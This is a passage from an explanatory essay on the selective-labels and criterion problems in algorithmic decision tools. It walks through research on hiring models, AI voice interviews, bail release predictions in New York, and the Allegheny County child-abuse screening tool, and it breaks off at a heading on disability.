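### The criterion problem

The mimic and the hiring models both learn from human judgment, since "hired" largely records the hiring team's vote. The recruiters see only the application, while the hiring team has spent hours watching the candidate solve problems and answer questions. The study is good evidence for training on the better-informed judgment, but much weaker evidence for preferring outcomes to judgment in general.

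The models will learn any prejudice the hiring team has. The team's rubric includes "cultural fit" as well as technical and communication skills. Research on elite professional firms shows how personal such assessments can be. One interviewer favoured anyone who played squash. Li and colleagues also mention an audit of another résumé-screening model, in which the two strongest signs of a good applicant were being called Jared and having played high school lacrosse. They cite a Reuters report that Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool after finding that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's".

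The obvious remedy is to train on job performance, but the company had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data, too few to train a model. Li and colleagues instead checked whether their existing scores were related to later ratings and promotions. They also included versions of the models that predict offers, whether or not the applicant accepted. The table gives regression coefficients. A positive number means people with higher scores did better, and an asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

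| Model | Top performance rating (180 workers) | Promotion (233 workers) |
|---|---|---|
| Mimic of the recruiters | −0.28* | −0.10 |
| Supervised model of hiring | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Exploration model of hiring | 0.04 | 0.16* |
| Supervised model of offers | 0.17* | −0.02 |
| Exploration model of offers | 0.16 | −0.02 |

The mimic does worst on both measures, so there is no sign that recruiters pass over likely hires to find people who will excel at the work. But each column depends on roughly 20 successful people, since about 13% of workers received the top rating and 8% were promoted. All the workers had also already passed the firm's selection process, so the comparison has the same restriction of range as Dawes's study of graduate students.

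Managers also decide the ratings and promotions, so the criterion problem that medical schools face arises here too. Supervisors' ratings agree only weakly with objective measures of output. Li and colleagues cite research in which managers wrongly judged women to have less potential than men. Objective measures are flawed too. A count of sales, for example, depends on the salesperson's assigned territory and leaves out time spent helping colleagues.

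A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a model's scores correlate 0.4 with supervisors' ratings, and the ratings correlate 0.5 with the workers' real output. The correlation between the scores and real output must then lie within

0.4 × 0.5 ± √(1 − 0.4²) × √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.20 ± 0.79

or anywhere from −0.59 to 0.99. It is high if the model has picked up the part of the ratings that reflects good work, and may even be negative if it has picked up the supervisors' prejudices. The correlation with ratings can't distinguish the two cases. Li and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that the models would improve the firm's decisions by the firm's own standards.

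### Interviews by an AI voice agent

Li and colleagues say that the ideal test would assign screening methods to applicants at random, which they could not do with old records. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran such a trial on interviews for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, working with a recruitment company. An AI voice agent interviewed some applicants and human recruiters interviewed others, using the same guide. In every case a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the results of a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer.

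*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the company received 70,884 applications and randomised 67,056 of them. The main results compare the 53,660 assigned to either a human or an AI interviewer. The rest of the randomised applicants could choose their interviewer, and 78% chose the AI.

Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the applicants in the AI group and 8.70% of those in the human group, an increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. The company's recruiters had not expected this. About half of them had predicted worse retention after AI interviews, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

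An offer is a recruiter's judgment, and the interview format may have affected it. Recruiters had conducted the interviews they reviewed in the human group but not in the AI group, which could explain some of the extra offers. Starting work and staying depend less on the recruiter's opinion, but they also rise when a company makes more offers. If the extra offers had gone to people of the same quality as before, starts and one-month stays would each have risen by about 12%. One-month stays rose by 17%, or about 4% per offer (1.17/1.12 = 1.045), and this excess is the evidence of better selection. Among applicants who accepted an offer, Jabarian and Henkel found that those in the AI group were 6% more likely to be employed a month later.

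Staying for a month isn't the same as doing the job well. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report in a later version of the paper that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. Jabarian says in Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* that the retention advantage lasted up to four months. Both findings are useful, but the productivity comparison covers only people who were hired, and the two groups of hires are no longer random samples of the applicants. The company had no part in the analysis, though Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

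The authors attribute the gains to consistency. Human interviewers vary in which topics they cover and how they ask about them, while the AI agent varied less and covered slightly more topics. In the symbols used earlier, the agent improved X, the information about each applicant, and left the judgment D to people. Better interview notes would help a model trained on either kind of target, but they wouldn't supply the missing results of rejected applicants.

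### Scoring future leaders

A firm can also pay experts to create labels, train a model on them, and then check the model against people's careers. Bronkhorst and Becker did this in *Use of artificial intelligence in leadership competency development and selection* (2026). Their data came from assessment centres, where candidates for leadership jobs respond to simulated business problems and trained assessors rate them on competencies such as strategic thinking.

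*Can an algorithm judge a future leader?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a model that recognises competencies in applicants' written answers. Its developers collected answers from 15,411 applicants to 283 companies, about 33 million words in all. An algorithm found 38 groups of words and ideas that tended to occur together, and psychologists interpreted each group as a competency. Experts then labelled examples of each competency, and the model learned to recognise them in new answers without any data on applicants' later careers.

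In a new sample of 1,168 applicants, the model's scores correlated 0.63 with those of three assessors, each with more than 30 years' experience. Across the study's samples, this correlation ranged from 0.63 to 0.73. The model's scores were also spread more widely across the rating scale than the assessors' scores. Its correlations with the outside criteria ranged from 0.51 to 0.54, which would be impressive for a model trained only on experts' labels.

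One sample used to test the model against careers had just 80 leaders, all from one manufacturing company. With so few people, a correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value from about 0.33 to 0.66. Bronkhorst also works for a firm that sells assessments. Career progress has the criterion problem too, because it consists largely of promotions that other managers decided. If those managers and the assessors admire the same style of writing or speaking, the model can predict careers by recognising that style, whether or not it makes anyone a better leader.

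The reliability of expert labels also depends on what the experts rate. King's College London's *Helping to make HR evaluations clearer and more meaningful for employees* reports that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of assessment-centre scores averaged only 0.38 for competencies but reached 0.91 for how well a candidate handled each exercise. A firm commissioning labels may therefore get much less noise by asking assessors how well a candidate dealt with an angry customer than by asking them to rate the candidate's "understanding of emotions".

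## Bail decisions: outcomes known only for people released

Bail records have the same gap as recruiters' records, because a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the defendant is released. But judges in a busy city get their cases largely by chance, depending on who is on shift, and some release far more people than others. Li and colleagues used similar chance assignment to check their hiring results, and some methods in bail research depend on it.

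### Release decisions in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied 758,027 release decisions after arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Soon after an arrest, a judge holds a hearing that lasts a few minutes. The judge sees the charge and the criminal record, listens to the lawyers, and either releases the defendant or sets bail, a sum the defendant loses if they don't return to court. People who can't pay usually wait in jail. About 74% of defendants were released, including those who paid bail, and about 15% of those released later failed to appear in court.

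Kleinberg and colleagues trained their model to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. This was the natural choice under New York law, which lets judges set bail to make sure that people return, but not to stop them committing another crime. The features X were the charge and the defendant's record and age, but not race, ethnicity or sex. The model adds together many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions, and fits every new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. It could learn only from defendants who had been released, because those in jail had no chance to miss court.

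The judges and the model often disagreed about who was risky to release. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants in the top 1% of predicted risk, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear in court.

Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated a court that jails defendants in order of predicted risk, highest first. If it jailed as many people as the judges did, missed court appearances would drop by 24.7%, from about 11 per 100 defendants to between 8 and 9. If it instead allowed the same rate of missed appearances as the judges did, it could jail 41.9% fewer people, or about 15% of defendants instead of 26%. They call the 24.7% drop a reduction in "crime", their shorthand for the bad outcome under study, which here is missing a court appearance.

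To get these figures, the researchers needed outcomes for people whom the model would release but the judges had jailed. They estimated these from the outcomes of released defendants with similar predicted risk.

### Why similar released defendants can mislead

If D = 1 means release and Y = 1 means failing to appear, filling in the results this way assumes that

P(Y=1 | X, D=0) = P(Y=1 | X, D=1)

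The assumption is that jailed people, had they been released, would have failed to appear in court as often as released people with the same recorded features. This is false if judges make good use of information that the data doesn't record.

Suppose 100 defendants have the same charge, age and record. Sixty have a relative in the courtroom who promises to bring them back, and 10% of this group would fail to appear if released. The other 40 came alone, and 40% of them would fail to appear. The judge sees the relatives, but nobody records that they came. She releases the 60 and jails the 40. A developer who sees 6 failures among the 60 will assume that 4 of the 40 would have failed to appear, when the true number is 16.

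The error does more damage when the developer compares the model with the judge. Suppose the judge also released 40 people with a different kind of record, 8 of whom failed to appear. The model recommends jailing these 40, whose risk is 20%, and releasing the 40 who came alone, whose risk it puts at 10%. The developer would report that this exchange cuts failures from 8 to 4, when it actually raises them to 16.

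Kleinberg and colleagues tested how much the missing outcomes could affect their simulation by assuming that jailed defendants were much riskier than released people with the same predicted risk. The gains shrank but did not vanish. The researchers also used a method that does not require filling in the missing outcomes.

### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduces a method called contraction. It starts with the people a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known, and has the model remove people from that group until it is as small as the group a stricter judge released.

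1. Find two judges with comparable cases. Each hears 100. The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 fail to appear, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 11 do.
2. Rank the lenient judge's 90 by the model's predicted risk.
3. Move the riskiest 20 to jail on paper, which leaves 70 free, the same number as the strict judge released.
4. Look up what happened. If 11 of the 20 failed to appear, then 7 of the remaining 70 did.
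5. Compare the model's 7 failures with the strict judge's 11.

Jailing 20 more people chosen at random would have prevented about 4 of the lenient judge's 18 failures to appear. The strict judge's 20 extra detentions prevented 7, so she has some skill, but the model's 20 prevented 11. The model can also match her record with fewer detentions. If 7 of the 10 people with the highest predicted risk failed to appear, jailing those 10 would prevent as many failures as her 20 extra detentions did.

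In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues sorted judges into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released roughly 83% of defendants and the strictest about 61%. Among the defendants the most lenient group released, using the model's risk predictions to choose whom else to detain could have matched the stricter groups' lower failure rates with around half as many extra detentions. The stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just the riskiest of those remaining.

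Contraction requires that defendants are assigned to judges almost at random. If the lenient judge sat on quiet mornings and heard mostly shoplifting cases, we could infer little about the strict judge's defendants from her 100. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compared judges who worked in the same borough and month, and on the same day of the week.

Contraction also needs judges who differ in leniency. The model can remove people from the group that the most lenient judge released but cannot add anyone, so contraction can only test policies that jail more people than that judge did. That judge must also have heard enough cases for the count of failures to be reliable.

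The remaining requirement, which statisticians call positivity, is that every kind of defendant must have some chance of release, or P(D=1 | X) > 0 for every X. If no judge releases people on a certain charge, their outcomes after release are unknown, and the model's predictions for them are guesses that no one can check. Contraction leaves such people in jail, so it can't show whether the model would be wrong to free them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes learning from the experts' decisions in cases where they all agree.

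Even when all this holds, the 7 failures in the example result from a judge's decisions followed by a model's. The lenient judge had already jailed 10 people, perhaps because of something she saw in the courtroom, and a model working alone might have released some of them. Contraction is therefore better evidence about whom to jail next than about what would happen if a model replaced the judges.

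### A judge who releases everyone

Differences in leniency can also reveal how risky the jailed defendants are as a group. Suppose a court assigns cases at random to three judges:

- one releases 70% of defendants, and 14% of those released fail to appear
- one releases 80%, and 16% fail to appear
- one releases 90%, and 18% fail to appear

The failure rate among released defendants rises by 2 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the release rate. Extending this line to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone gives an estimated failure rate of 20% for all defendants, including those who were jailed. The middle judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 16% of those released fail, which accounts for 0.80 × 16 = 12.8 failures. The other 7.2 must come from the 20 people she jailed, so their estimated failure rate is 7.2/20 = 36%. Assuming that they would fail at the same rate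 as the people she released would have given 16%.

Economists call this approach a leniency design. It cannot identify which of the 20 would have failed to appear, but it gives an average for the group, which is enough for many purposes. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used it to estimate the average risk of white and Black defendants in New York, including those in jail. These averages let them calculate how much of the gap in release rates reflects different risk. They attribute two-thirds of the gap to different treatment of white and Black defendants who had the same potential for misconduct.

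A developer can use the same averages to correct a model. If a model trained on released defendants gives some group an average risk of 16%, and the leniency design estimates the group's true average at 20%, the model's scores for that group are too low on average. The correction is accurate only if the line is. When the most lenient judge releases 95% of defendants, the line needs to be extended only slightly to reach 100%, so its exact shape hardly matters. When she releases 60%, it must be extended much further, and a curve too slight to see in the data could change the estimate a great deal.

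### A copy of the judges

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model on the judges' decisions to predict whether a judge would release a defendant with given features. They compared the judges, this model of the judges and a model trained on outcomes on the same cases. The model of the judges did better than the judges themselves, as Goldberg's models of psychologists had done better than the psychologists, and the outcome model did better than the model of the judges.

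Unlike Goldberg's psychologists, a bail judge sees the defendant in person and so can use information that the model lacks. The judges still did worse than the model. When they departed from their own usual rule, whether because of a defendant's manner or their own mood, they did more harm than good on average. The example of the relatives in court shows how an outcome model could go wrong, but New York's judges, at least as a group, seem to have had little skill at using such information.

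Kleinberg and colleagues compared the outcome model with judges by counting failures to appear. This measure favored the model, which had been trained to predict them, because the judges may have had other aims too.

### Aims that the label leaves out

A judge might jail a man because he has threatened his wife, even though he would certainly return to court. She might release a mother whose children have nobody else, even though the mother often misses appointments. A model trained on failures to appear would count both decisions as mistakes. The model looks better than the judge because the label leaves out some of what the judge cares about, a problem Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted payoff bias.

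New York Focus' *Death at Rikers* (2021) reports that New York judges have long cited flight risk when setting high bail, when their real worry was public safety. If so, the recorded decisions reflect a concern outside the legal target, flight risk, and a model trained to predict those decisions would learn that concern too.

Researchers can answer part of this objection by measuring the other things judges might want. In the simulations, crime fell in every category, including violent crime, although the model had learned only from missed appearances. People who miss court also tend to be the people whom the police arrest again, so jailing those most likely to miss court also reduces rearrests. Judges might also care about racial inequality. When the researchers barred the model from jailing a larger share of Black and Hispanic defendants than the judges did, missed appearances still fell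 by more than 20%. These checks work only for aims that courts record, so they can't address the case of the mother with no childcare, because the data contain nothing about her children.

Critics of risk assessment object to using rearrest as the outcome. The Bail Project's *On Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools (Algorithms)* argues that arrest data do not objectively represent criminal activity, because police watch communities of colour more closely and so arrest more people there, whether or not more crime takes place. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people released in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new offence, and that police catch half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. The rearrest rates are then 10% and 5%. A model trained on rearrest will predict that people from the first neighbourhood are twice as likely to offend, and neither contraction nor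 a leniency design will expose the error, because both methods treat the recorded outcome as correct.

Failure to appear is less affected by this problem because it depends on who turns up in court rather than where officers patrol, which gives the New York study an advantage over studies that predict rearrest. But policing still affects the criminal records among the model's features. The label is also broader than the flight the law is concerned with, because it includes people who forgot their court date or couldn't get time off work.

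### Mistakes that no preference can explain

Economists have also tried to test judges' decisions without assuming exactly what the judges want. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) examines which release decisions reflect systematic prediction errors and which might reflect a judge's own priorities or private information. A judge who jails low-risk people may just dislike failures to appear more than her colleagues do, so to prove an error, researchers need to find a pattern of decisions that no degree of harshness would produce.

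Rambachan (2024) derives such a test in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*. A judge who predicts accurately releases people whose risk is below some threshold and jails those above it. Whatever her threshold, and even if she uses private information to estimate risk, the average risk of the people she releases can't exceed the threshold, and the average risk of those she jails can't fall below it.

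Suppose a judge releases some people with record A, and 30% of them fail to appear. If she judged their risk correctly, her threshold for jailing someone is at least 30%. She also jails some people with record B. Cases assigned at random to more lenient judges show that at most 15% of these people would have failed to appear, so if she judged their risk correctly too, her threshold is at most 15%. It can't be both, so she has misjudged how A and B relate to risk.

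The argument assumes that the judge has no reason besides risk to treat A and B differently. If A were "has young children", she might knowingly accept a higher risk, and the test would prove nothing. Researchers must therefore decide which characteristics could matter to a judge for reasons other than risk, and compare only defendants who share those characteristics.

Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting the risk of misconduct, given the defendant's characteristics. The other judges may also make errors, because the test detects a mistake only when a judge's possible priorities and private information can't explain the decisions. He also finds that replacing judges with an algorithm only in the cases where these mistakes occur, rather than in every case, would improve on current practice.

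### Judges who override an algorithm

Courts that use risk models generally leave the decision with the judge. In New York City, an assessment before the first hearing estimates how likely a defendant is to return to court (Data Collaborative for Justice, 2025). The judge then receives a recommendation for release without conditions, a recommendation against it, or advice to consider all options.

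Such recommendations influence judges. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared similar cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that a lenient one raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences judges face for their decisions, since a release that the algorithm supported may be easier to defend. Recommendations also affect later training data. If judges jail people in a group that a model wrongly marks as high-risk, the court can't observe the outcomes that would correct the model unless it releases some of them to learn what happens, a form of the exploration used in the hiring study.

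Judges who disagree with an algorithm's recommendation may have information that the algorithm lacks. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the United States to adopt a risk assessment. By law, judges there may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

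Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, she is compared with a policy of releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she is more lenient will then have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, so any difference comes from skill at choosing whom to release. The judge jailed some of the people in the algorithm's 80%, so their outcomes if released are unknown. The researchers therefore used a leniency design within this low-scoring group, extending the trend from judges who released fewer of them to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had been released. They repeated this for different release rates.

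On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed appearances, only new crimes or only violent ones, weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, or used other cutoffs.

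The successful minority were similar to their colleagues in age, background, politics, years of experience and leniency. They also overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The one clear difference was that far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

The successful judges differed from the less successful ones in how they used information that was not on paper. Angelova and colleagues trained a further model to predict the judges' release decisions from the recorded features, much as Goldberg had modelled his psychologists. This model did better than the less successful judges, so a copy would improve on them, but it did worse than the successful judges. The successful judges' private information was evidently valid, and a copy built from the recorded features would lose it.

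The less successful judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They were also more easily swayed by recent events. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, these judges became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants, without any detectable fall in misconduct. In a survey, they put far more importance on demographic factors such as race. The successful judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The survey is consistent with the pattern of decisions, though both are only suggestive about causes.

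These results complicate the finding from New York that judges' private information was mostly noise. An average over all judges hides the few who are skilled, and a model trained on everyone's decisions would mainly learn the habits of the other 90%. A court that wanted to train a model on judgment would do better to copy the best judges, but it would need outcomes to identify them, because it couldn't do so from their experience or release rates. It could also start recording the facts these judges rely on, such as a defendant's finances or need for treatment. Models trained on either outcomes or judgment would then have some of the information that only the judge has now.

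## A child-abuse hotline: combining case outcomes with screeners' decisions

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose that developers who have records of both outcomes and expert decisions train AI on the decisions in cases where the experts agree and on the outcomes in the rest. They tested the idea on calls to the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh.

The hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year. A call screener either screens a report in, which sends a social worker to the family's home, or screens it out. An investigation burdens the family, but a child can die if the screener misses a real danger. The screener knows what the caller said and can look up the family's history in county databases. Since August 2016, screeners have also seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that uses the same databases. The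 county must investigate reports of physical or sexual abuse, according to its Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). The tool therefore matters for the other reports, where someone thinks a child may be at risk of harm and the screener decides whether to screen the report in.

### Why removal is narrower than risk

The tool predicts whether a court will order the child removed from home within two years (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), while the screener judges whether the child is at risk. A mother who starts drug treatment after a social worker's visit may keep her child, even though the screener was right to send the social worker.

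The county chose removal as the target because it is so serious and depends less on individual workers' habits than milder measures do. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) gives a similar reason for using this target in another county's tool. Removal involves some discretion, but it is one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own records.

Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Harm is the construct, Y*, whereas the recorded outcome, Y, is whether the child was removed. Some children are harmed but not removed, and the label is "not removed" both when a visit makes a home safe and when the visit was unnecessary.

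De-Arteaga and colleagues also worry that the target could change the agency. If screeners came to favour calls likely to end in removal, the agency would mostly visit families it was going to separate. Families who could benefit from other help would get less of it, and parents would have more reason to see the agency as an adversary.

### What each model finds

The study used 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, the first call about each child in that period. No risk model was in use yet, so risk scores could not have influenced the screeners. The data contained more than 800 variables, including families' earlier contact with child welfare, jail and public benefits, but not what the caller said.

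An outcome model learned to predict removal within 730 days of the call. The county could record this outcome only for calls that screeners had screened in. A second model learned to predict the screeners' decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues kept two further results out of the training data to use as a check: whether the investigating social worker substantiated the allegations, and whether the agency offered the family services.

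The researchers ranked the screened-in calls by each model's score and looked at the top 25%. The county can investigate about 40% of calls, but screeners accept many of those on the caller's information alone, so the scores matter most at a cutoff of around 25% to 35%. The model of screeners' decisions was much better at finding cases that were later substantiated or given services, while the outcome model was much better at finding cases in which a child was later removed from home.

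Screeners were evidently responding to kinds of risk that the removal label leaves out. But social workers decide which reports are substantiated and which families receive services, and they may share the screeners' ideas about which families need attention. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence about what the agency regards as risk than about how safe the children were.

### Building the combined label

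The method has to find cases on which screeners would agree, although only one screener handled each call. It works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict the screeners' decisions, and adjust its probabilities so that, among calls given a 95% chance of being screened in, screeners did screen in about 95%.
2. Keep the calls where the model is at least 95% confident and the screener did what it predicted.
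3. Discard any call where the confidence depends too heavily on the decisions of a few screeners.
4. Use the screener's decision D as the label for the calls that remain, and the outcome Y for the others.
5. Train a new model on these combined labels.

The third step is necessary because one screener may take nearly all the late-night calls about teenagers and always screen them out. The model will then predict those decisions confidently, but only because that one screener is consistent.

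To detect this, De-Arteaga and colleagues use influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if some of the training data counted slightly more. For screener h, who handled n cases, the influence on the prediction for a call with features x is

influence of h = (1/n) × the rate of change of P(D=1 | x) as the weight on h's cases rises from 1

They calculate this from the fitted model's derivatives, so they don't have to retrain the model for every screener. The calculation requires a smooth model, such as a logistic regression or a neural network, but the final model can be a different kind.

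A call passes if no screener has more than a negligible influence on its prediction. Otherwise, at least 80% of the total influence must push towards the predicted decision, and the influence must be spread widely enough across screeners. To measure the spread, the researchers rank screeners from most to least influential and take the average rank, weighted by influence. With ten equally influential screeners, the average is 5.5, above the study's threshold of 4. If one screener has 90% of the influence and the other nine share the rest equally, the average is 1.5, and the call reverts to its outcome label.

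The 95% rule also limits the problems unobservables can cause. If screeners' decisions on some type of call depended on what the caller said, a model without that information couldn't predict them so confidently, so the method leaves such calls out of the agreed set. But the method can't teach the new model how good screeners interpret a call.

When screeners consistently agree, their decisions can label cases that have no observed outcome. A call they would almost certainly screen out can be labeled "no risk" even though nobody investigated it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* tested this earlier on the same county's data and found that it made little difference. Its model confidently predicted many screen-ins but few screen-outs. The expert labels in the later study probably help mainly by marking as at risk some children who were never removed from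 their homes.

### When the combined label helps

Call the agreed set A and the combined label L, which equals D inside A and Y outside it. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove, in their Theorem 3, that

if P(L = Y* | A) ≥ P(Y = Y* | A), then E|Y* − L| ≤ E|Y* − Y|

If the screeners' decisions match the construct at least as often as the outcomes do within the agreed set A, the combined labels are at least as accurate overall as the outcomes, because the two sets of labels can differ only within A.

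Five invented calls show how this works. A 1 means that the screener screened in the call, a court removed the child, or the child was truly at risk.

| Call | Predicted chance of screening in | D | Y | Y* | Combined label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent with a record of drug problems | 97% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Baby with a brother in foster care | 98% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third neglect report this year | 96% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
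| Many reports, all several years old | 96% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No earlier reports | 60% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first four calls are in the agreed set. The screeners were right about three of them, and the labels based on removal are right for two, so the condition holds. Across all five calls, the combined labels contain one error and the outcome labels contain two.

Now suppose the child in the third call was safe all along. The screeners are then right about two of the four calls and the removal label is correct for three, so combining the labels raises the number of errors from one to two. The county's files would look the same, because they don't include Y*.

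### Switching models or leaving the case to a person

De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two other ways to use the agreed set. A hybrid system keeps two separate models, applying the model of the screeners to new calls in the agreed set and the outcome model to all others. A deferral system gives no score for calls in the agreed set and leaves them to the screener.

A hybrid and deferral should lead to nearly the same decisions if the people using the system are as consistent as those who supplied the data, but the two approaches suit different organisations. A hybrid could bring the judgment of a leading hospital's specialists to clinics that have no specialists. Deferral may be safer where staff would treat a score that matches their view as independent confirmation, even though it only reflects what their colleagues usually do.

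On the hotline data, the model trained on combined labels did better than the hybrid. It found considerably more substantiated cases and families given services than the outcome model, and about as many removals. One likely reason the hybrid did worse is that it ranks two kinds of score on one list, and a 96% chance of being screened in does not mean the same as a 96% chance of removal.

Earlier research on learning to defer used a different rule, under which a model hands a case to a person who is likely to predict the recorded outcome better. De-Arteaga and colleagues tried one such system, which roughly matched their own model on removals but was significantly worse on substantiation and services. The system measures screeners' skill by how well they predict removal, so their ability to notice any other kind of risk doesn't count.

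### Simulated experts, good and bad

The researchers simulated emergency-department triage, using real patients' vital signs, so that they could measure accuracy against a known definition of who needed priority. Patients needed priority if they would be admitted to hospital, were over 65 or were in severe pain, but the outcome label recorded only admission. Twenty simulated experts made the decisions.

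The table shows each model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who needs priority above a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| How the experts behave | Model of the experts | Outcome model | Combined labels | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess about one group of patients, accurate on the rest | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Usually wrong about that group, accurate on the rest | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
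| Half of them screen out every woman | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| All of them screen out 80% of women who need priority | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| One expert sees 95% of women and screens them all out | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| All of them screen out every woman | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

In the second row, a model that simply copies the experts does worse than chance, yet the experts' decisions still improve the combined model. The 95% rule filters out their mistakes, which are too irregular to pass, and keeps their sound judgments about older patients and those in pain. The simulation's design favored this result, because the researchers made the experts highly accurate on exactly the patients whom the outcome label misses.

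The fifth row shows why the influence functions matter. When De-Arteaga and colleagues relaxed the rule on opposing influence enough that one expert's habits passed the check, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.60. No such check can help in the last row, where all twenty experts share the same near-certain bias and the method treats it as expert knowledge.

### Agreement as evidence

The method assumes that experts who agree are right. The hotline data can't test this, because when every screener shares a belief, the record looks the same whether the belief is correct or mistaken. The selectors at St George's were also consistent, and part of what they agreed on was unlawful discrimination.

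De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking how much the combined labels change the share of each group that the model selects, and treating a large change as a warning sign. In the simulation where every expert screened out every woman, the gap between the shares of women and men selected changed by 59 percentage points. In the other three biased simulations it changed by 10 to 21 points, although the combined model was no less accurate overall than the outcome model.

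The combined labels seem to have added little racial disparity on the hotline data. Of the calls in the top 25%, 50.0% involved a Black child when the model used combined labels and 48.8% when it used outcomes alone, compared with 40.5% of all calls. But this check compares one label with another, so it would not detect a prejudice that screeners shared with the caseworkers and courts that decide on removals.

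An organisation could get better evidence by having outside experts rate a sample of the agreed cases, or by investigating a few calls that screeners would confidently screen out. The second option is the exploration used in the hiring study, and here it would mean sending social workers to families that no screener suspects.

### Overriding the Allegheny tool

The deployed tool does not use combined labels, so only the screeners who read its scores can supply knowledge that the removal label misses. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions with a rule that would screen in every child whom the tool scored as high-risk. An *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the work with corrected data from the county. The table gives the corrected share of children screened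 in, for reports where workers had a choice.

| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Workers' overrides kept the gap well below what the tool alone would have produced. In a blog post about the research, GroupLens (2022) describes a worker who checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant. But the rule would also have screened in 58% of all children, a higher share than the workers screened in from either group, and some of the extra gap may come from that higher rate. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem in their bail study by matching release rates.

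The correction changed the accuracy comparison more. With the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also object to judging workers by the tool's targets, because the workers had a different goal.

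An earlier study for the county, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), used a different standard. It counted a screen-in as accurate if the investigation led to further action, and a screen-out as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Both measures depend on other people's decisions, so they also have construct gaps.

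Rittenhouse (2026) finds that introducing the tool reduced the differences between Black and white children in both screening and removal, and that welfare probably improved for both groups. This is compatible with the research on overrides, because Rittenhouse compares workers with and without the tool, while Cheng and colleagues compare workers who have the tool with the tool alone. Workers using the tool may well be fairer than either workers or the tool alone.

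The best evidence that such a tool can help children comes from a different county. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial with 4,681 reported families, in which teams of social workers could see a removal-risk score for some families but not for others. Children's hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower in the group with scores, although the teams investigated the same overall share of families in both groups. Hospital records are a better test than removals because the agency doesn't decide who is admitted.

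The teams' notes suggest that the score saved them effort in searching a family's history and let them pay more attention to what had changed at home. They did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. Although the model was trained on a narrow outcome, it was useful to people who did not base their decisions on its score alone.

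### Disability and the lawsuit

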